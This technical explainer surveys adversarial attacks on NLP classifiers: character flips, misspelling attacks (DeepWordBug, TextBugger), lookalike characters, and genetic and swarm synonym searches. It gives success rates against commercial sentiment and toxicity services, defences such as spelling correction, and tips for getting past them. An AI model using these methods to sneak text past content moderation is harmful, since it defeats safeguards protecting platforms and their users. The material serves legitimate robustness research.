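They first trained their own toxicity classifier on comments from Wikipedia discussions. Then they ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments until the classifier gave each one less than a 15% probability of being toxic. Each flip became a training example consisting of the text before the flip, the position of the changed letter, and the new letter. The imitator, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, learned to predict the position and the new letter from the text. It produces a flip in 12 milliseconds without computing a gradient.

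The best imitator needed an average of 5.05 flips per comment to change the classifier's label, compared with 4.6 for HotFlip with a beam of 5, 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of 10, and 56 for random flips. The imitator was 19 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of 5 and 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of 10.

The researchers then tested whether its flips would transfer to Google's Perspective service, whose parameters they couldn't see. They altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer classified them as toxic, then submitted them to Perspective. The average toxicity score fell from 0.90 to 0.67 after an average of five flips. Changing "die" to "dke" in "to be driven away and die" lowered that comment's score from 0.82 to 0.32.

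The attack changed the label of 42% of the comments, by a lenient criterion. The researchers classed scores above 0.7 as toxic, below 0.3 as non-toxic and anything between as uncertain. They counted a move from toxic to uncertain as a success, so a fall from 0.71 to 0.69 was enough. To check that the insults remained recognisable, they asked annotators to judge comments altered by a slightly weaker version of the imitator. The annotators judged 87.6% of the altered toxic comments to be toxic, compared with 89.8% of the unaltered ones.

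HotFlip's changes don't always transfer this well. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, found that passages optimised against one retriever did poorly against others. They also cut the time needed to produce a 50-token passage from about four hours with an earlier implementation to 15 minutes, by averaging the search query vectors before computing gradients.

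### Gradient search over mixtures of words

HotFlip can't flip letters in BERT because BERT's one-hot entries represent tokens, not letters. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that HotFlip's letter gradients exist only in character-level models.

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, attack BERT by replacing whole tokens, and they postpone the choice of token until the end. Their method gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at every position. The model receives the average of the token vectors, weighted by those probabilities:

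e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j).

If a position is 90% "film" and 10% "movie", with the same vectors as in the snapping example, the model receives 0.9 × (0, 0) + 0.1 × (0.5, −0.2) = (0.05, −0.02). Probabilities can change by small amounts, so the attack can take many small gradient steps, as PGD does on images. This method, called *continuous relaxation*, replaces a choice between separate options with quantities that vary smoothly.

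A mixture might fool the model even if none of the words in it would. To reduce this risk, the attack adds random noise to the weights at each step and passes them through a function called the Gumbel-softmax. The function has a temperature setting, and at low temperatures each mixture is close to a single real token drawn at random. After 100 steps, the attack draws up to 100 texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one that the model misclassifies.

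The attack minimises a quantity with three parts. The first is the model's preference for the correct label over the next most likely one. The second is how improbable the text is under a language model, which discourages gibberish. The third is the difference in meaning from the original, measured with BERTScore, which compares the vectors that a language model assigns to each token in context. The last two are penalties that a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh, whereas HotFlip's word-level constraints rule a change out completely.

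On AG's News, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, a success rate of 97.4%. On IMDB, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 3.0%. The method also works as a hard-label attack. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities against GPT-2, an OpenAI language model fine-tuned for the task, then sampled texts from them and submitted these to BERT. This lowered BERT's accuracy on AG's News to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries per text.

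Some of the published examples show that the penalties allow substitutions that change a sentence's meaning. In one pair of sentences, the premise says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official criteria "where available". The hypothesis originally said that there is "no assigned value" for the maximum concentration, and the model correctly labeled this a contradiction. When the attack changed "no" to "varying", the label became entailment. Many people would agree with the new label, so it's doubtful that the model made a mistake. In a news item about talks on joining the European Union, the attack replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona".

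The success rate also depends heavily on the settings. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the attack on BERT with its default settings, and it succeeded on only 42.1% of AG's News texts but 83.4% of SST sentences. On AG's News, the average sentence similarity score was 0.93 in their test and 0.82 in the original test. Since their altered texts stayed closer to the source texts, a heavier similarity penalty may account for much of the difference in success rate.

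The method is also inefficient. It stores a number for every token in the vocabulary at every position, or about 1.3 million numbers for a 43-token text with BERT's vocabulary, although most successful attacks change only a few tokens. It can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them. *TextGrad* compared attacks on a BERT model trained on SST and found that the method succeeded on 85.7% of texts and took 11.4 seconds per text. TextFooler, which doesn't use gradients, succeeded on 82.8% and took about one second per text.

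## How can misspellings fool a classifier whose workings are hidden?

HotFlip needs the target model's gradients, which a commercial service doesn't reveal. An attacker who sees only confidence scores can hide each word in turn to find which ones affect the scores most, then misspell those so that a word-level model treats them as "unknown".

Two black-box attacks from 2018 use misspellings to fool classifiers: DeepWordBug, which Gao and colleagues published in January, and TextBugger, which Li and colleagues published in December.

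### How DeepWordBug scores a word

DeepWordBug can rank words by any of four scores. Let F be the model's confidence in its original label and x₁ … xₙ the words of the text. The scores for the word xᵢ are:

- *Replace-1*: F(x₁ … xᵢ … xₙ) − F(x₁ … unknown … xₙ), the fall in confidence when an unknown word takes its place.
- *Temporal head*: F(x₁ … xᵢ) − F(x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the change when the word joins everything before it.
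- *Temporal tail*: F(xᵢ … xₙ) − F(xᵢ₊₁ … xₙ), the change when the word joins everything after it.
- *Combined*: the temporal head score plus λ times the temporal tail score, where λ is a weight that the attacker sets.

Gao and colleagues illustrate the scores with the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant". With invented confidence values for the label "positive", the calculation looks like this:

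| Score | With "favorite" | Without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | This is definitely my favorite restaurant: 0.95 | This is definitely my UNKNOWN restaurant: 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Temporal head | This is definitely my favorite: 0.90 | This is definitely my: 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Temporal tail | favorite restaurant: 0.85 | restaurant: 0.50 | 0.35 |

With λ = 1, the combined score is 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65.

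The temporal head score can mislead because it ignores the words that come after the one being scored. After reading only "a terribly", a sentiment model may lean towards "negative", although in "a terribly funny film" the word strengthens the praise. The tail score compares the model's outputs for "terribly funny film" and "funny film", so it takes the later words into account.

Gao and colleagues point out that a recurrent network such as an LSTM can produce all the head scores in a single pass, but this requires reading the network's output after every word. An attacker without that access has to submit each partial text separately, so a 40-word text takes about 40 queries for any one of the basic scores and about 80 for the combined score.

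### Misspelling the top-ranked words

DeepWordBug then works down the ranking and makes one random edit to each word. It can swap two neighbouring letters ("Team" becomes "Taem"), substitute a letter ("Texm"), delete one ("Tem") or insert one ("Tezam"). The edits are limited by *edit distance*, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, so a swap counts as two. The published algorithm ranks the words only once and keeps editing until it reaches the limit, even if the label has already changed.

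A random edit could produce another real word, but Gao and colleagues consider this unlikely because few possible strings are in a model's dictionary. The argument is weaker for short words, many of which are one letter away from another word.

The kind of misspelling made little difference to the word-level model. "Taem", "Texm" and "Tem" are all missing from its dictionary, so the model receives the same input for each. Swaps were somewhat less effective, but only because each one uses two units of the limit, so the attack changes fewer words. Enlarging the dictionary from 5,000 to 20,000 words also had little effect.

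### What DeepWordBug achieved

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on eight datasets of news, reviews, questions, encyclopedia entries and email, with a limit of 30 edits per text. It reduced accuracy by an average of 68.1% for a word-level LSTM and 48.6% for a character-level convolutional network. These are relative losses, calculated with the same formula as the success rate. Edits at random positions reduced accuracy by 6.8% and 11.0%, respectively.

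Each headline figure comes from the best of the four scores for that model, which was the temporal tail score for the LSTM and replace-1 for the convolutional network. On the convolutional network, the temporal head score was no better than random choice. The temporal scores suit networks that process tokens in order, which a convolutional network doesn't do. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture would do better to use replace-1, which still removed 63.0% of the LSTM's accuracy.

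Thirty edits is a high limit for short texts. The average AG's News item in this test had 41 words, so the attack could misspell nearly three quarters of them. On the Enron emails, the longest texts, 30 edits affected only 16% of the words. One altered email in the paper begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae an". Gao and colleagues believe most readers would understand such texts, and they cite a psychology experiment in which jumbled letters slowed readers by only about 11%.

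The result for random edits on AG's News is also puzzling. Thirty random misspellings should destroy most of the important words in a 41-word item, yet the LSTM's accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.3%. Misspelling the words ranked highest by the temporal tail score lowered it to 21.3%. Ranking the words clearly helps, but this comparison may exaggerate the benefit.

In the Enron dataset, 70% of the unknown words occurred in spam, so the model learned to treat an unknown word as a sign of spam. Misspelling words therefore worked better for making legitimate email look like spam than for the spammer's goal of making spam look legitimate.

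The character-level network has no "unknown" token to exploit, so the attack replaced important characters with spaces instead. Replacing one letter in "could" and one in "reform" changed the network's label for a news item about a trial in Saudi Arabia from World to Science/Technology, with 81% confidence.

### How TextBugger chooses its edits

TextBugger saves queries by starting with whole sentences. It submits each sentence of a document separately, discards those whose label differs from the document's, and starts with the remaining sentence that gets the highest confidence. In a negative review, it would skip a sentence praising the lead actress if the classifier labelled that sentence positive. It then scores each word in the chosen sentence by how much the confidence falls when that word is deleted. For a review with ten sentences of 20 words each, scoring every word would take 200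 queries. Scoring the ten sentences and then the words of one sentence takes about 30.

For each important word, TextBugger tries five edits:

- inserting a space into a short word ("weak" becomes "wea k");
- deleting a letter other than the first or last ("foolish" becomes "folish");
- swapping two neighbouring letters inside the word ("fooilsh");
- replacing a character with a lookalike or a neighbouring key ("fo0lish");
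- replacing the whole word with one of its five nearest neighbours among pretrained word vectors ("silly").

It submits all five versions, keeps the one that lowers the model's confidence most, and moves on to the next word. It stops as soon as the label changes, and gives up if the sentence similarity score falls to 0.8 or below. DeepWordBug, by contrast, makes a random edit without checking its effect.

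The white-box version of TextBugger fooled an LSTM on 86.7% of IMDB reviews, 80.2% of the short MR reviews, and 94.8% of a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. It changed about one word in ten in the MR reviews and the comments.

### The test on commercial services

Li and colleagues ran the black-box version against nine online sentiment services and fastText, a Facebook model that they could download. These are the results on IMDB reviews:

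| Target | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words TextBugger changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 43.6% | 70.1% | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 34.5% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 56.3% | 100.0% | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 68.1% | 100.0% | 1.2% |
| Facebook fastText | 86.7% | 67.0% | 85.4% | 5.0% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 79.6% | 92.0% | 2.2% |
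| TheySay | 86.0% | 9.5% | 94.3% | 4.1% |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 63.8% | 90.0% | 1.4% |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 57.3% | 97.2% | 8.9% |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 31.1% | 65.7% | 6.1% |

Three edits to one negative review made Amazon's classifier change its label from negative, with 100% confidence, to positive, with 89% confidence. The edits added a space inside "weak" and replaced characters in "Unfortunately" and "terrible" with lookalikes.

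TextBugger beat DeepWordBug on every target, although DeepWordBug changed more words, a fixed 10%. Li and colleagues attribute this to picking the most damaging edit instead of a random one. The choice of misspelling wouldn't matter against a model that maps all misspellings to "unknown". But TextBugger most often inserted spaces against Azure and Amazon, and substituted characters against Watson and fastText, which suggests that some of these systems didn't treat all misspellings alike. TextBugger also had edits that DeepWordBug lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of picking the most damaging one.

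Services that detect toxic comments were harder to fool. TextBugger succeeded against Google's Perspective on 60.1% of texts, compared with 33.5% for DeepWordBug. Against four other systems, TextBugger succeeded on 58% to 82% of texts. In a reader study, people still gave nearly all the altered texts their original labels.

Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which said they would fix them in the next version. The figures are for systems from 2018 and can't be used to judge what the companies offer now.

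### What subword tokenisers changed

BERT's tokeniser splits a misspelled word into fragments instead of treating it as unknown. It takes the longest entry in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then does the same with the rest. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) gives the example of "natuee", a typo for "nature", which becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". BERT has a vector for each fragment, but none has much to do with nature.

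Kumar and colleagues tested whether BERT handles a misspelled word better when it is split into fragments than when it is treated as unknown. They compared BERT's own tokeniser with one that left misspelled words whole, so that BERT treated them as unknown, on the task of rating how similar two sentences are. Without typos, the correlation with human ratings was 0.89 for BERT's own tokeniser and 0.69 for the substitute. When they replaced 10% of all characters with characters from neighbouring keys, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.41, losses of 0.24 and 0.28. For random typos, then, the fragments seem to be at best slightly better than an unknown token.

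When an attacker chooses the typo, fragments are worse. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, tried every permitted one-letter edit to a film review until one changed the label. They left the first and last letters of each word alone, along with stop words and words of fewer than four letters. The table gives each model's accuracy on sentences from SST after a single edit:

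| Model | No attack | Swap | Delete | Neighbouring key | Insert | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM | 79.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 58.6% |
| Character-level LSTM | 70.3% | 53.6% | 48.8% | 40.8% | 33.8% | 32.6% |
| BERT | 90.3% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 54.3% | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Before any edits, BERT was 11 points more accurate than the word-level model. After two edits, its accuracy was 24.6%, compared with 40.2% for the word-level model. Pruthi and colleagues checked 50 of the altered reviews that had fooled a model, and 48 still expressed the same sentiment to a reader.

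Their explanation is that BERT gives the attacker more options. There are six ways to swap neighbouring letters inside "beautiful", seven ways to delete one, and about 200 ways to insert one. To a word-level model, nearly all of these are the same unknown word, so the attacker effectively has one option. BERT splits almost every misspelling into a different sequence of fragments, and one of those sequences may push it towards the wrong label. The table fits this explanation. The kind of edit matters little for the word-level model, as Gao and colleagues also found, but BERT's accuracy falls further as the number of possible edits grows.

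The choice of word also matters. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) used gradients to find the word BERT was most sensitive to. One keyboard typo in that word cut accuracy on SST from 92.9% to 69.0%, compared with 86.1% for a typo in a random word and 91.7% for one in the least important word. In one sentence the attack changed "inspire" to "inspird", which BERT's tokeniser splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd". Ten people, given three seconds per sentence, noticed typos in the most important words slightly less often than typos in the least important words, which tended to be very common ones such as "it".

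Sun and colleagues found insertions the least harmful kind of typo, but Pruthi and colleagues found them the most harmful, probably because the two studies inserted letters differently. Sun and colleagues imitated accidental typing, and their examples of insertions double a letter, as in "applee", which leaves most of the word's fragments intact. Pruthi and colleagues let the attacker insert any letter at any position inside the word.

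### Typos in more recent tests

Random typos do far less damage than chosen ones. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of several classifiers on text with simulated typing mistakes. BERT's accuracy on SST fell from 92.3% to 87.5% with one typo for every ten words, and to 73.5% with four. The higher rate amounts to eight random typos in a 20-word sentence. It lowered accuracy by about 19 points, compared with 44.5 points for the single chosen edit in Pruthi and colleagues' test. The typos also made BERT's token sequences about 30% longer, because they broke whole words into fragments.

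RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining, lost less accuracy, falling from 93.9% to 86.1% at the highest misspelling rate. Tang and colleagues focused on PIXEL, which processes an image of the text and so needs no tokeniser. It lost only 3 points, but it started at 85.5%, so it was still less accurate than RoBERTa on the most heavily misspelled texts. Building word vectors from characters also helps. *CharacterBERT* (2020) compares such a model with BERT on a medical language task. The character-based model led by less than one point on clean text and by about five when 40% of the words in the test set were misspelled.

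The simulated typos came from a program by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) that imitates slips on a real keyboard. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, they describe the program and use it to test 18 open language models. The typos harmed mathematical reasoning more than deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is a classification task. The models also coped better with these realistic typos than with random letter changes, possibly because they had seen similar mistakes in their training data, but an attacker can choose misspellings that people rarely make.

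### Letters that look alike

A misspelling can also keep a word's appearance by using similar characters from elsewhere in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (Eger, Şahin and colleagues, 2019) describes VIPER, an attack in which each character has a given probability of being replaced by one of up to 20 lookalikes, such as an accented version of the same letter. VIPER doesn't look for important words, so it makes no queries to the classifier. Six people who tried to restore the original sentences got at least 93% of the characters right, even when VIPER had changed 80% of them.

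VIPER lowered the toxicity score of 24.1% of toxic comments when it replaced one character in ten. This measure of success is lenient because any fall in the score counted, whether or not the label changed. More than half of the successful attacks happened to alter one of 20 offensive words that the researchers had listed, so an attacker who targeted such words would probably do better.

The simplest attack only adds accents to letters. Eger and colleagues countered it by replacing every unusual character with the ordinary one that looked most like it, and the models then performed almost as well as on clean text. This worked less well against more varied lookalikes, some of which resembled a different letter more than the letter they replaced.

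### Correcting the spelling first

One defence against misspellings is to run a spelling corrector before the classifier. Gao and colleagues tried this with a free autocorrection program. DeepWordBug had reduced an LSTM's accuracy on AG's News from 88.5% to between 12% and 15%, depending on the kind of edit. After correction, accuracy rose to 82.1% for texts with inserted letters, but only to 62.4% for texts with deleted ones. When the attack deleted two letters from each targeted word, correction raised accuracy only to 33.7%, not far above the 25% that guessing among four topics would give.

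The attack in that test did not account for the corrector. Pruthi and colleagues set a harder test by attacking the corrector and the classifier as a single system. Their corrector is a small neural network that predicts the intended word from the misspelled one and the rest of the sentence. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of each letter in between. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" therefore have the same representation, and swapping letters inside a word has no effect.

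The network knows 10,000 words and needs a fallback for the rest. It can pass the word through unchanged, consult a second network with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or put in a neutral word such as "a". The table shows BERT's accuracy on SST with each version, and with two other defences:

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Further training on altered texts | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
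| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition, passing words through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Word recognition, second network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recognition, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The neutral word gave the best protection, although the version with the second network recognised words better, getting 6.9% wrong compared with 10.6% for the neutral-word version. Protection also depends on how many different inputs the attacker can get through to BERT. On average, the neutral-word version produced a distinct output for only 11.3% of the possible misspellings, compared with 14.7% with the second network and 30.3% when unrecognised words passed through. The neutral word in effect removes the extra options that the attacker had gained from BERT's tokeniser.

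On another task, judging whether two sentences were paraphrases, the version that uses the neutral word lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84% because it deleted correctly spelled names. The test left out edits to the first and last letters of a word. The recogniser relies on those letters most, so an attacker who changed them might do more damage.

Li and colleagues tested a Microsoft spell checker against TextBugger. On IMDB, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20.8% against Amazon and from 100% to 32.2% against Azure. DeepWordBug's fell to 9.8% against Amazon and 15.9% against Azure. TextBugger remained more effective partly because it can replace whole words. The spell checker undid fewer than 10% of those replacements, since most were correctly spelled words. Li and colleagues suggested that attackers facing a spell checker should use more whole-word replacements.

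## How does a genetic algorithm find a fooling set of synonyms?

An attack that only swaps words for synonyms gets past a spell checker, but it has to choose among an enormous number of combinations. A text with 20 replaceable words and eight synonyms for each has 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, versions. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take nearly 400 million years. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculate that real IMDB reviews have a median of 10³¹ possible versions under similar rules.

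*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, April 2018) introduced a black-box attack that searches these combinations with a *genetic algorithm*. This kind of algorithm imitates natural selection by keeping a population of candidate solutions, combining the better ones, and randomly changing the results.

### Counter-fitted embeddings

The attack first needs synonyms for each word. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source because they don't reliably separate synonyms from antonyms. Reviewers use both "worst" and "better" to rank one film against others, so the two vectors can be close together. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) reports that the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a widely used set of pretrained vectors, include both "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

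*Counter-fitting* adjusts existing vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance d between two words as 1 minus the cosine of their vectors, and it minimises the sum of three penalties:

- For each pair of antonyms, the penalty is max(0, 1 − d), which pushes the words apart until their vectors are at right angles.
- For each pair of synonyms, the penalty is d, which pulls the words together.
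- For each pair of words that started out close, the penalty is any increase in d, which preserves what the original vectors captured about meaning.

Suppose "expensive" and "cheaper" start with a cosine similarity of 0.7. Their distance is 0.3, so the antonym penalty is 0.7, and the procedure moves them apart. If "expensive" and "costly" start with a cosine similarity of 0.6, their distance and synonym penalty are both 0.4, and the procedure moves them together.

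Mrkšić and colleagues adjusted the GloVe word vectors using 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, which took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The correlation between the vectors' similarity rankings and human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58.

Counter-fitting leaves some words that aren't synonyms close to each other, although Roth and colleagues write that it leaves only synonyms close. After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists "date", "days" and the Spanish preposition "sobre" among the neighbours of "on".

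Small differences in meaning can also add up. Jia and colleagues linked each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours, then to its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. One resulting group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". An attack that replaces the same word several times could therefore end up with a word that means something very different from the original.

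### Changing one word

Alzantot and colleagues call their basic step Perturb. It changes one word of a text as follows:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. It finds the word's eight nearest neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors and discards any at a distance of more than 0.5.
3. It uses a language model to score how well each candidate fits the surrounding words, and keeps the best four.
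4. It submits the text to the target model with each of these four in place, and keeps the one that gives the highest confidence in the label the attacker wants.

The attack uses a language model because a word's list of neighbours is the same in every context. For "plot", the list might contain both "storyline" and "conspiracy", but only "storyline" suits a film review.

### One generation of the search

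The attack creates a population of 60 texts, each by applying Perturb once to the original. The *fitness* of each text is the target model's confidence in the label the attacker wants. If the fittest text already gets that label, the attack stops. Otherwise it copies that text into the next generation unchanged and creates 59 new ones.

To create a new text, the algorithm draws two parents at random, favoring fitter texts. It builds a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other (*crossover*), then applies Perturb to the child (*mutation*). The attack stops after 20 generations if no text has fooled the classifier. Each use of Perturb takes up to four queries, for a maximum of about 5,000 per attack.

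Suppose the original is "The movie had terrible acting and a boring plot", and the attacker wants the label "positive". Here is a population of only three texts, with invented confidence values:

| Text | Confidence in "positive" | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|
| The movie had *horrific* acting and a boring plot | 0.30 | 50% |
| The movie had terrible acting and a *tedious* plot | 0.20 | 33% |
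| The *film* had terrible acting and a boring plot | 0.10 | 17% |

No text has reached 0.5, so the attack continues, and the "horrific" text survives unchanged. Suppose the algorithm draws the "horrific" and "tedious" texts as parents. They differ in two places, so there are four equally likely children: one with both changes, one with only "horrific", one with only "tedious", and the original sentence. Suppose the algorithm produces the child with both changes, which scores 0.42.

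Perturb now picks "plot". The language model rules out "conspiracy". With "storyline" the score would be 0.45, and with "intrigue" it would be 0.55, so Perturb chooses "intrigue" and the label becomes "positive". (Three changes in nine words would exceed the limit that Alzantot and colleagues set, so in practice this sentence would have to be part of a longer review.)

Crossover can combine useful changes that arose in different texts. It can also remove a useless change, because the other parent may still have the original word. Applying Perturb repeatedly to a single text offers neither advantage.

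### What the genetic attack achieved

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified IMDB reviews and a simpler network that classified SNLI sentence pairs. They used 1,000 reviews, cut to 100 words each, and 500 sentence pairs, all of which the models had classified correctly. The attack could change at most 20% of the words in a review and 25% of those in an SNLI hypothesis.

On IMDB, the attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. Repeatedly applying Perturb to a single text succeeded on 52% of reviews and changed 19% of the words. On SNLI, the genetic attack succeeded on 70% of pairs and changed 23% of the words, while repeated Perturb never succeeded within the limit. Hypotheses in this test averaged nine words, so the limit usually allowed only two changes.

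These results show that the population helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from crossover, because developing 60 texts at once also gives the genetic attack far more attempts than a search that develops one.

In one review, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" twice and with "horrifying" once, "considered" with "regarded", and "kids" with "youngsters". These changes flipped the classifier's label from negative (78.0% confidence) to positive (59.8%). In an SNLI sentence pair, replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis changed the label from entailment to contradiction. Twenty volunteers still gave most altered reviews their original labels. Retraining the LSTM on 1,000 altered reviews did not make it more resistant to the attack.

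The original attack could replace the same word more than once, so the replacements could drift from the word's original meaning. This drift might explain some of the attack's success. To prevent it, Jia and colleagues allowed only neighbours of the original word as replacements. Their version still reduced a convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 7.9%, although it had 40 generations instead of 20 and could change any number of words. The predicted label of one review changed from negative to positive when "found" became "discovered" in "I've finally found a movie worse than".

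### Sememes and particle swarms

*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) replaced both the source of synonyms and the search method. Its substitutes come from HowNet, a database that describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called *sememes*. One word can replace another if they are the same part of speech and HowNet gives the same sememes for at least one sense of each.

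Substitution using HowNet produced an average of 13.9 substitutes per word on IMDB, compared with 3.4 for the genetic attack's method and 3.6 for WordNet, a dictionary database. For "pie" in the phrase "breaks the pie dish", WordNet had no substitutes, while HowNet had more than 60, including "cheese", "ham", "popcorn" and "chocolate". These are all foods but hardly synonyms. Swapping them would seldom change whether a film review is positive, but it could easily change whether one sentence follows from another.

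The search method is *particle swarm optimisation*, which was inspired by flocks of birds. Each particle is a version of the text. The algorithm records each particle's best version so far and the best version found by the whole swarm, as measured by the target model's confidence in the label the attacker wants. In each round, a particle may copy some words from its own best version and then some from the swarm's best. During the search, the probability of moving towards its own best falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while the probability of moving towards the swarm's best rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles explore different changes early on and converge later.

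After each move, the algorithm replaces a random word with probability max(0, 1 − 2m), where m is the share of words already changed. This probability falls from 80% when 10% of the words have been changed to 50% when 25% have, which discourages excessive changes.

Zang and colleagues compared several combinations of substitutes and search methods, each with a population of 60, at most 20 rounds, and a limit of 25% of the words. These are some of the success rates against BERT:

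| Substitutes | Search | IMDB | SST | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings and language model | Genetic | 87.5% | 66.2% | 44.3% |
| WordNet | Genetic | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| WordNet | Particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |
| HowNet | Particle swarm | 98.7% | 91.2% | 78.9% |

On the short texts in SST and SNLI, having more words to choose from helped more than a better search did. With WordNet substitutes, switching from the genetic search to the swarm added 2.5 points on SST and 6.6 on SNLI. Then switching from WordNet to HowNet added another 10.3 and 16.3 points, respectively.

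The new attack succeeded every time against an LSTM on IMDB. The genetic attack succeeded 86.9% of the time in the same test, below the 97% that Alzantot and colleagues had reported, even though it could now change more of the text. The two teams attacked different LSTMs, and Zang and colleagues did not allow replacements outside the model's vocabulary.

Loosening the genetic attack's limits on embedding distance and language-model score raised its success rate against BERT on SST from 66.2% to 83.5%. But people then gave the original label to 56.5% of the altered sentences, down from 74.5% and not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the extra success probably came from sentences whose correct label had changed.

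### Searching with labels alone

The genetic and particle swarm attacks both need confidence scores to measure fitness. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, found a way to run a genetic search without them. Their attack starts with a heavily altered text that already fools the model and then makes it more like the original. It has three stages:

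1. It replaces words in random order with random synonyms of the same part of speech, drawn from each word's 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours. It stops when the label changes or when it has replaced 30% of the words.
2. It puts original words back, starting with those that most improve the sentence similarity score, for as long as the text still fools the model.
3. It runs a genetic search with a population of 30 in which fitness is the similarity score. It discards any text that no longer fools the model.

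The target model only has to show whether a text still gets the wrong label. The attacker can compute similarity without querying it.

On IMDB, the random start changed 20.1% of the words. Putting original words back reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic search reduced it further to 3.1%. The hard-label attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.0% to 1.1%. TextFooler, which uses confidence scores, left it at 13.6% and changed about twice as many words. On AG's News, the hard-label attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 5.8% and changed 12.2% of the words.

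The genetic attack did better here despite having less information, partly because it could make many queries. Each mutation tries the original word first and, if that fails, up to 50 synonyms. With 30 texts in the population, one generation can take about 1,500 queries, and the search can run for 100 generations.

In *TextHacker*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave each attack 2,000 queries per text. Against BERT on IMDB, the hard-label attack succeeded on 77.0% of reviews, the particle swarm on 60.3%, and the original genetic attack on 50.9%. On the much shorter MR reviews, the particle swarm had the highest success rate, 74.4%, and the other two both succeeded on about 66%. The hard-label attack probably does better on long reviews because it starts by changing many words, which quickly fools the model. The original genetic attack builds up its changes from single words, and at its usual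 settings 2,000 queries allow only about eight generations.

With fewer queries, the hard-label attack still fools the model but has few left to repair the text. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) allowed 1,000 queries per IMDB review. The hard-label genetic attack changed 18.8% of the words, close to the 20.1% that Maheshwary and colleagues had found after the random start alone. LBA, a new attack that starts the same way, changed only 3.7%. It records which positions have tended to change the label and uses this record to choose which candidates to query. When both attacks were limited to 700 queries, ten volunteers correctly labelled 90.6% of the reviews altered by LBA, but only 64.4% of those altered by the genetic attack.

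### A genetic attack from 2026

Researchers are still developing genetic attacks on these older classifiers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, which hides a word and looks for candidates whose vectors fit the four words on either side. The 2018 attack looks for neighbours of the word itself. As in Perturb, GAversary then keeps the candidate that moves the model's output furthest towards the wrong label.

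The researchers compared it with BAE, an attack from 2020 that uses BERT to propose replacements:

| Target and dataset | Accuracy before attack | After BAE | After GAversary | Words changed by BAE | Words changed by GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MR | 76.8% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| BERT, MR | 84.2% | 36.5% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 20.7% |
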